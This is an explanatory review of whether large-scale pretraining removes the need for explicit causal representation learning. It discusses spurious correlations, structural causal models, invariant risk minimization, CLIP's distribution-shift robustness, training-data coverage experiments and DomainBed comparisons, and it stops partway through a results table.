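# Whether large-scale pretraining makes explicit causal representation learning unnecessary

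## What causal representation learning promises and what pretraining does instead

Causal representation learning (CRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as pixels, the variables that produced the data and often the causal relations among them. Researchers hope that a model built on those variables will keep working when conditions change. In pretraining, a developer trains one model on a very large general dataset, usually to predict missing or next parts of the data, and then uses or adapts it for particular tasks. A model that serves many tasks in this way is called a foundation model. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, describe CRL and pretraining as routes to the same goal, a representation that carries over to unfamiliar data. The dispute is over whether pretraining makes CRL unnecessary.

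### Cows, camels and shortcuts

The field's stock example is a set of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in the desert. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical neural network trained to tell the two animals apart in such pictures. The network scores well but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to label green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

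The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which is an association that holds in the training data but may not hold when conditions change, because it does not reflect the mechanism of interest (here, whatever makes an animal look like a cow). A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a correlation to score well on data like the training data. The change from pasture pictures in training to beach pictures in use is a distribution shift.

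Real systems have behaved this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image recogniser a picture of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water and seashore but no animal. They then measured the effect on photographs from camera traps, which sit at fixed spots in the wild. A classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from locations it had trained on and 41% from other locations. Background was only part of the cause, because cropping the pictures to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20% but widened the relative gap between them.

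Ordinary training gives a network little reason to avoid the shortcut. Its principle is empirical risk minimization (ERM): among the available predictors $g$, pick the one with the smallest average loss on the training data,

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(y_i, g(x_i)).$$

A rule that identifies cows by grass is wrong only for the few cows that stand elsewhere. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns this example into a small numerical test. The background agrees with the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, depending on the data source, and its signal is a hundred times larger than the animal's, so a learner that minimizes only average loss will rely on the background.

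### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

To say what the network got wrong, causal researchers use a structural causal model, a set of variables each computed from its direct causes and some noise. For the photographs, three lines are enough:

$$A := U_A \qquad B := f(A, U_B) \qquad X := G(A, B, U_X)$$

Here $A$ is the animal, $B$ the ground and $X$ the image. The $U$ terms are noise, which covers everything the model leaves out, such as pose and light. The sign $:=$ has a direction, so changing the animal can change the ground, but not the other way around. Suppose half the pictures show cows, 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels stand on sand.

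An observational question asks what share of the sandy pictures show cows. Here it is 10%, written $P(A=\text{cow} \mid B=\text{sand}) = 0.1$. An intervention sets a variable from outside. If the photographer leads every animal onto sand, the second line becomes $B := \text{sand}$ and the other two stay the same. The share of cows is then $P(A=\text{cow} \mid do(B=\text{sand})) = 0.5$, because moving an animal onto sand does not change its species. The network with the shortcut is in effect using the 10% figure when the correct one is 50%. A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as how a given photograph of a cow on grass would have looked if the same cow had stood on sand. Answering it requires keeping that picture's noise (its pose and light) fixed and changing only the ground.

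The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks these three kinds of question in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and observational ones, but the reverse does not hold. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning on the lowest level and bandit algorithms, which learn by trying actions, on the middle level.

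The cow example shows why answers on the bottom rung do not determine answers on the next. Suppose the causal arrow runs the other way, and herders keep cows where grass grows and camels where it does not. This model can produce exactly the same percentages as the first, so no number of animal-and-ground records could distinguish the two. But if somebody turned all the pasture into desert, the share of cows would fall to 10% under this model and stay at 50% under the first. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with storks and human births, which correlate across Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both.

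ERM does not just risk a wrong answer in such cases; it can prefer one. Arjovsky and colleagues give a purely numerical model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2) \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2) \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

The best least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both inputs puts weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, the effect. That weight is 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20, which leaves little for $X_1$, the cause. The prediction is very accurate without interventions, but its error becomes huge if someone intervenes to set $X_2$ to a million. Only predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone keeps the error bounded under every intervention on $X_2$.

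### The programme of 2021

Classical causal methods start from a table whose columns already mean something, such as altitude or temperature. Images have no such columns. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes for this very example, causal assumptions are unlikely to hold among pixels but could hold among the hidden variables behind the picture. Schölkopf and colleagues made the search for those variables into a research programme. They write the observation as

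$$X = G(S_1, \dots, S_n),$$

where only $X$ is visible, and ask for both the variables $S_i$ and the equations that connect them. In one design they sketch, an encoder compresses the image into a few noise variables, a middle stage applies the structural equations, and a decoder rebuilds the image. Training compares the rebuilt image with the original.

Reconstruction alone does not identify the right variables, because infinitely many alternatives reproduce the data equally well. Causal representation learning therefore adds assumptions about how the world changes. One is that causal mechanisms are independent, meaning that the process that generates the data consists of modules that neither influence nor carry information about each other. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland sit at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries,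 so a model that predicts temperature from altitude carries over from one country to the other, while one that predicts altitude from temperature does not.

The other assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. In the photographs, the causal description splits into three factors,

$$P(A,B,X) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(X \mid A,B),$$

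and a move to the beach alters only the middle one. At the level of pixels nearly everything changes. The quantity an image classifier estimates, $P(A \mid X)$, can change too, wherever the image leaves some doubt about the animal. A learner that had the causal factors could keep two and relearn one, which should take fewer examples than starting again.

This last step is the main promise, and in 2021 it was largely a forecast. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves say that the variables a method can extract depend on the shifts, interventions and other supervision available. Magliacane's lecture slides, *Causal Representation Learning* (2026), split the work into finding the variables and then finding the relations between them, and list the extra help that methods draw on: restrictions on the equations, paired views of the same scene, interventions, or order in time. The field's standard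 is identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions determine the variables up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

### What pretraining optimises

Pretraining asks for none of this. Four objectives account for much of it.

In next-token prediction, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. Training lowers the loss

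$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A good model correctly gives "grass" a high probability after "the cow grazed on the". Masked prediction hides some of the words in a text, or some patches of an image, and trains the model to fill them in from what remains. If the hidden patch lies under a cow, grass is again a good guess. Image-text matching uses one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for captions. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they do not. Denoising adds random noise to an image and trains the model to remove it. Diffusion image generators start from pure noise and repeat the removal step many times.

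All four of these losses are forms of ERM, with the target taken from the data itself instead of from human labels. None has a term that represents a causal variable, an arrow or an intervention. They also don't discourage the association between cows and grass, which is useful for filling in a hidden patch.

What changes is the data. A collection of billions of captioned pictures will contain cows on beaches, in barns and on trucks, and some of the captions will mention it. Schölkopf and colleagues have a causal reading of why this might help. A robust predictor should minimise its worst loss over a family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that interventions could produce, not its average loss over one distribution:

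$$\min_g \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(Y, g(X))].$$

"Toward Causal Representation Learning", the paper that set out the CRL programme, already accepts pretraining as a partial substitute. It describes pretraining on a huge corpus as a way of approximating generalisation across a family of distributions, provided the corpus is diverse enough to carry information about the other distributions in the family.

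### The critics' claim and the defenders' claim

The critics' case predates today's foundation models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed methods based on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton advises building in only the methods that can discover things like space, objects or symmetries, rather than simple ideas about them.

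Applied to CRL, Sutton's argument is that if causal structure helps prediction, a large enough learner with varied enough data will find as much of it as it needs, without being limited by a researcher's guess about that structure. This is an extrapolation, since Sutton's essay does not discuss causality. The argument also fits CRL less well than it fits hand-written chess knowledge, because CRL learns its variables from data and builds in a general assumption about how mechanisms change. One could call this a method of discovery in Sutton's sense.

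Critics have also replied to Pearl's ranking. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) point out that data a model receives passively can be more than observational, because human text contains many reports of what people did and what happened as a result. They generated strings in an invented language from 59,049 small structural causal models and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next token. For 1,000 of the causal models, the network was trained only on noisy results of interventions, with no worked counterfactuals. It still answered counterfactual queries about them with an average error of 0.016, against 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. The experiment used a toy world with four variables and linear equations, and the training data included worked counterfactuals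 for all the other causal models. Even so, the result refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never get past association.

Defenders can accept all of this. Schölkopf and colleagues ask why we shouldn't just train a huge model on all possible interventions, and they concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat the benchmarks for unfamiliar data, at least in the short term. But they object that nobody can test in advance whether the data were diverse enough, and if they were not, the error under an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. For example, if every picture of a cow showed it on grass, more pictures would not help a model recognize cows elsewhere. They add that when causal assumptions are true, a learner that ignores them should do worse than one that uses them.

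*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the necessity of causality "does not depend on model scale", at least when a system must be accurate, fair, private and robust at the same time. But the paper also counts "implicit" methods as causal, including data curation and training across many environments. By that definition a well-chosen pretraining corpus is already a causal method, so a critic could accept the claim while conceding little. The paper's simulation of hospital readmissions also gives implicit methods some support. A model that used the explicit causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but an implicit method with weaker causal knowledge did better at a hospital that neither model was trained on. The simulation is a single synthetic example, offered only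 as an illustration.

### Three questions inside "unnecessary"

Much of the disagreement arises because people can mean three different things when they call explicit CRL unnecessary. They may mean that pretraining gives robust prediction, so that the model still recognises the cow on the beach. They may mean that it gives internal variables that match causes, with the animal and the ground as distinct quantities inside the network. Or they may mean that a pretrained model correctly answers questions about interventions, such as what happens to the share of cows if the pasture turns to desert. *Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, a workshop held in Morocco in May 2026, asked whether "causal abilities" can emerge from scale alone, and "causal abilities" could mean any of the three.

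Robust prediction does not require the other two. If both animals appear equally often on every kind of ground in the training images, the ground does not help ERM predict the animal, and the resulting classifier may discard information about the ground. Such a classifier will do well on beach pictures, but it has no variable for the ground and cannot be used to work out how a picture would look on grass.

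Matching variables do not guarantee robustness either. A network could represent the animal and the ground separately while its final layer relies on the ground. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's frozen activations, would find both variables, but the network would still label the cow on the beach a camel. The variables are also not enough to predict the effects of interventions. A model that has both $A$ and $B$ but lacks the direction of the arrow between them cannot choose between 50% and 10%, which is why Magliacane treats the relations as a separate task.

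Correct answers about interventions are weak evidence that a model represents causal variables internally. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference between seeing and doing by noting that closing umbrellas does not stop the rain, but a language model that has read this can repeat it without representing umbrellas or rain as causal variables. In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's toy world, the network's answers were almost perfect, yet linear probes read one coefficient of its causal models with at most about 50% accuracy at any layer, where guessing gives 33%. The network may well have stored that coefficient in a form that linear probes miss. In a worked example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte also overwrote a different coefficient in the activations, and the answers changed as the altered equations predicted, which is better evidence than a probe alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026),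 in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that causal interpretations of language models' internals often go beyond the evidence. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, describe a growing but heavily debated belief that such models have learned the true generative factors.

A model that takes both images and text could correctly explain that a sandy background does not change whether an animal is a cow or a camel, and still mislabel a photo of a cow on a beach.

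## How diverse pretraining data can produce robustness without causal structure

Ordinary training can produce a classifier that recognises the cow on the beach, even without information about which variables are causes. Diverse pretraining data could help in three ways. Pooling many sources weakens a correlation that holds in only one of them. A large enough collection may already contain cows on beaches, so the test case is familiar. And a model fitted to varied data may learn many features, some of which keep working when others fail. The three explanations imply different behaviour on data that the collection left out.

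### Diluting a correlation

Suppose a training set pools pictures from several sources, each with equal numbers of cows and camels. In one source the ground matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) 95% of the time. In the others it matches half the time, so it carries no information. If the biased source supplies a share $w$ of the pictures, the pooled reliability of the ground is

$$r(w) = 0.95w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5 + 0.45w.$$

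Now add the animal's shape as another cue, and suppose it points to the right animal 85% of the time in every source, independently of the ground once the animal is fixed. For an animal that looks like a cow but stands on sand, the best estimate of the probability that it is a cow is

$$\frac{0.85\,(1-r)}{0.85\,(1-r) + 0.15\,r}.$$

| Share of pictures from the biased source | Pooled reliability of the ground | Probability that the animal is a cow |
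|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 23% |
| 80% | 86% | 48% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 68% |
| 25% | 61.25% | 78% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 83% |
| 1% | 50.45% | 85% |

The answer changes from camel to cow when $r$ drops below 85%, which happens when the biased source supplies less than about 78% of the pictures. Accuracy then rises from 0% to 85% on a test set where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The learner still does not represent which cue is a cause. It follows shape because shape is equally reliable in every source, while the ground's reliability falls when averaged across sources.

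Dilution works only if the other sources lack the bias. If the ground matched the animal 80% of the time in them, it would still match 87.5% of the time in an even mixture, and the classifier would still label the cow a camel. Dilution can also fail if the model can tell the sources apart. If the biased pictures share a recognisable camera style, the rule with the lowest loss treats the ground as 95% reliable in pictures with that style and ignores it in the rest, no matter how much data the other sources add.

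### Familiar cases and spare features

A simpler explanation than causal structure is coverage, meaning that the pretraining data already includes the kinds of images used in the test. A sketch of a cow is a distribution shift for a model trained only on photographs, but not for one whose training data includes thousands of captioned sketches of cows. If coverage fully explains robustness, a model's robustness depends on the choice of test and should collapse on any kind of image missing from the training data.

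The remaining mechanism, learning a wider range of features, can produce broader robustness. A network can't match millions of pictures with varied captions using grass and sand alone, so it must also learn features such as horns, humps and outlines. When the ground is no longer informative, the network can still use the outline. It could therefore do reasonably well on a style absent from its training data, provided that the style shares features with familiar ones and the final decision uses them.

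### Effective robustness and the CLIP result

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Researchers later built other test sets with some or all of the same classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassified.

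Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these sets too, so high accuracy under shift is not enough to call a model robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a quantity called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy. It comes from fitting a straight line to the ordinary models' results after a logit transform of both accuracies. If a model has 80% standard accuracy and the line predicts 68% shifted accuracy, but the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is 7 points. Another model may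 be more accurate on both sets, with 90% standard and 76% shifted accuracy, but if the line predicts 80% shifted accuracy for it, its effective robustness is −4 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. On natural shifts, meaning unmodified pictures from a different source, few models beat the trend, and most techniques designed for robustness made little or no difference. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but their results were inconsistent. One model trained on a Google collection of 300 million images beat the trend by 1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection fell 0.23 points below it. The gains were far larger on art, up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

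A year later OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match images with text on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the test's own categories, by comparing a picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picking the closest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. The best one scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 88.9% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which cover only 200 of the ImageNet classes. A leading ImageNet model of the time scored about 12 points higher on ImageNet (88.3%) but about 14 points lower on ImageNet-R (74.7%).

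Radford and colleagues then kept CLIP's features fixed and trained a new final classifier on the ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and most of the effective robustness disappeared. Since the features had not changed, the loss must come from how the new classifier weighted them. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies spare features and that later training on a narrow dataset can give too little weight to them. Radford and colleagues asked whether the new weights relied on spurious correlations in ImageNet but left the question open.

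### Captions, loss or data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its results did not show what caused its gain in robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss used to match images with text.

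A test of the captions' effect used the original Flickr text recovered for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. One set of models trained on the pictures with this text, and another trained on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's pretrained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, on about 15 million Flickr pictures that do make CLIP-style models more robust. They pretrained a network on the pictures without the text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training with all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.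 More than a hundred variations of the test prompts, and several contrastive losses applied to ImageNet itself, failed to reproduce CLIP's gain. To assess the effect of the number of images, they relied on the earlier experiments that shrank the training set.

The remaining explanation is the source of the pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same division among a wider range of models: those pretrained on web-scale collections are robust to the ImageNet shifts, and those pretrained on captioned ImageNet pictures are not. This result helps the critics in the dispute over causal structure, because changing the data achieved what years of changes to training methods had not. But Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets. They call the better ones "more diverse" without isolating what about the diversity helps, and a dataset can be diverse simply because it includes pictures like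 those in the test.

### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

There was already reason to suspect that CLIP's robustness comes from the coverage of its training data. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, but Radford and colleagues found that it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy benchmark. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels reached 92.5%. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP mostly sidesteps the problem of brittle generalisation, in the hope that a large enough dataset will make all data "effectively in-distribution".

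Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this suspicion on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Accuracy was 35% on test sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% on those with near copies. This correlation doesn't show that the near copies caused the higher accuracy, because a sketch with many near copies online may simply show a common, easy object. So they intervened on the training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and made LAION no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is.

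Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch dropped only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% at this model's ImageNet accuracy, so about 30 points of its advantage remained. Close matches matter even less after further training on a task. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) found that similarity was a weak predictor after such training, compared with how well the pretrained model already matched a picture to its label.

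However, the deletion removed sketches that resembled the test sketches but left in many other sketches, paintings and cartoons. The same group fixed this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used them to train and test classifiers that sorted the rest. At least 6.4% of the earlier "pruned" collection were renditions. They then built a training set of 57 million pictures that the classifiers identified as natural, trained CLIP on it from scratch, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

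| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When CLIP is trained without renditions, such as art and sketches, it loses more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. Adding more photographs does not close the gap. With training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, the photo-only model's accuracy on renditions stayed at around 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample. Most of CLIP's performance on art and sketches therefore comes from having similar images in its training data.

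On shifts between kinds of photograph (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the photo-only model had the same effective robustness as a model trained on all of LAION. Varied photographs, without sketches or paintings, are evidently enough to make CLIP robust to odd viewpoints and backgrounds. The experiment doesn't show whether these photographs help by diluting spurious correlations or by already including the odd viewpoints.

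### How far training reaches beyond its coverage

The 17.8% that remains is still well above guessing, so a model trained on photographs learns something about drawings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much more a model learns when other styles are added. They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles, keeping the size of the training set comparable. They always tested the models on sketches of the same held-out classes.

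| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles closed about 43% of the gap between photographs alone and full coverage, without any labelled sketches from the sketch collection. This is extrapolation, although to a similar style, since clip art and paintings have much in common with sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised the figure to about 70%. This may explain the earlier deletion experiment, since the model could combine photographs of dogs with sketches of other things to recognise sketches of dogs.

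More coverage hurt here, causing the drop from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a new shortcut, which was to classify any sketch as one of the classes sketched in its training data. Replacing those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers removed the problem, as this explanation predicts. Extra data can therefore create spurious correlations as well as dilute them.

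Generalisation failed on Quickdraw doodles. A model trained with doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on those classes and 1.7% on the others. Kempf and colleagues found that models which generalised better shared more features across styles in their final representation. The failing model processed doodles with more separate internal mechanisms, even when its final representations lined up. This supports the spare-features account, provided that a new style activates features the model already uses for familiar ones. The evidence for that condition is correlational, because the study compared models and styles but did not force a network to share features to see whether its performance on doodles improved. The training sets had at most about 10 million pictures, far fewer than OpenAI's 400 million.

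Newer encoders score much higher on the older robustness tests. The model in *DINOv3* (2025), trained on images without captions, beats its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, and comes close to the strongest models that learn from image-text pairs. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions are not essential. The scores are little evidence of extrapolation, because a web-scale image collection probably contains plenty of art, sketches and oddly placed objects.

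A harder test needs pictures that hardly anyone has posted online. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard ImageNet models except on natural shifts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test for newer models in *LAION-C*. They noted that blur, noise and compression, the standard distortions in older benchmarks, are common on the web, so they designed six stranger ones. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with stickers. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new pictures are about 70 from LAION, compared with 40 for the older distorted ones.

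They tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 people in a laboratory on sorting images into 16 categories. The best models matched the best human on the mosaics, strips and digital glitches, and far outperformed the best human on the other three distortions. People still did better than every model on the most severe strips. These results change the conclusion suggested by the sketch experiments, because the best current models handle some kinds of image that their training data almost certainly lacked.

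Even these models improve when their training data covers the distortions they are tested on. Li and colleagues started with a large CLIP model that had been trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it on the six distortions raised its average accuracy across them from 57% to 88%. Before this fine-tuning, the model had scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, so the shortfall came from the distortions and not from the categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from cues specific to the distortions.

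The successful models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between model and human errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think the models combine many cues, so that no single distortion disables them, and that these cues probably include background pixels. A model could then beat people on a picture half hidden by stickers partly because it still uses the grass to identify the cow.

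## How methods that seek causal features compare with ordinary training

Varied data made CLIP more robust, even though its loss has no term for causes. Other researchers have kept the data fixed and tried to make a model rely on causal features by changing the training rule. Most of their methods look for a relation between input and answer that stays the same across data sources. This is easier to measure than a full causal model, which these methods do not recover.

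### Invariance across environments

In this research, an environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one country or one hospital. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue for recognizing cows. The standard practice of shuffling the two collections together discards that information.

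Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to use it. IRM looks for a representation of the input for which one and the same classifier is the best choice in every environment. The practical version of the objective is

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network, which turns an input into a prediction, and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average loss in environment $e$. If the objective contained only these loss terms, it would be ERM. The number $w$ multiplies the prediction and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly from 1, so it is zero when no rescaling would improve the predictions there. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a nonzero gradient.

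The earlier numerical example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows why the gradient is squared separately for each environment. Let the noise variance $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $0.952\,X_2$ in the first and $0.976\,X_2$ in the second. ERM on the pooled data gives $0.968\,X_2$, which is too large for the first environment and too small for the second. The gradients in the two environments are +0.62 and −0.62. They cancel in the pooled data, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.78. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ has no penalty, because the best multiplier is 1 in both environments, but its total loss is 30, compared with 1.9 for the ERM predictor. Of these two predictors, the one based on the cause has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ is above about 36, so the result depends on the choice of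 $\lambda$.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
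|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ordinary training's on the training data, but almost 50 points higher on the test data. It came close to the accuracy of the network trained without colour, even though no one had specified that colour was the problem.

### When the penalty fails

The coloured digits have only one misleading feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how much depends on that ratio. In their model, a label $y$ of +1 or −1 comes with two groups of features,

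$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I) \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The first group relates to the label in the same way in every environment. The mean and variance of the second group, the environmental features, change between environments. The learner observes only a mixture of the two groups, but has unlimited data from $E$ training environments.

If the mixture is linear, the best solution to the IRM objective ignores the environmental features only when the number of environments, $E$, is larger than the number of those features, $d_e$. With fewer environments, some weighted combination of environmental features will typically have the same best weight in every environment. For photographs from five countries, this could be a blend of grass, sky, fences, season and camera type. The best solution includes this blend because it passes IRM's test for invariance and lowers the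 loss.

The problem is worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. The proof shows that the IRM objective allows such a predictor, but doesn't show that training would find it. Training on enough environments to cover the range of possible backgrounds would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do just as well. IRM would therefore depend on the same coverage that critics of causal methods hope to get from pretraining.

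Invariant risk minimization can also fail in practice. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the failures were clearest when the roles were swapped, so that colour rather than the digit was the stable cue.

### DomainBed

IRM is one of many methods for domain generalization, which means training on several sources of data and testing on a source not seen in training. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of these methods, testing them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared ERM with eight of the methods, including IRM, under the same conditions. Both researchers had also worked on the original IRM paper.

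Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two are variants of the handwritten digits, one coloured and one rotated. Three mix photographs with styles such as clip art, sketches or paintings. Of the other two, one combines four collections of photographs and one is the set of camera-trap pictures that Beery and colleagues used. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random combinations of settings per method. They repeated everything three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

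They picked the best of the 20 combinations by three rules. The first uses held-out pictures from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and scores the model on it. The third uses pictures from the test domain, which a real user would not have, so they treat it as an oracle and not a valid benchmark.

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
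|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training pictures | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out a training domain | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain pictures (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

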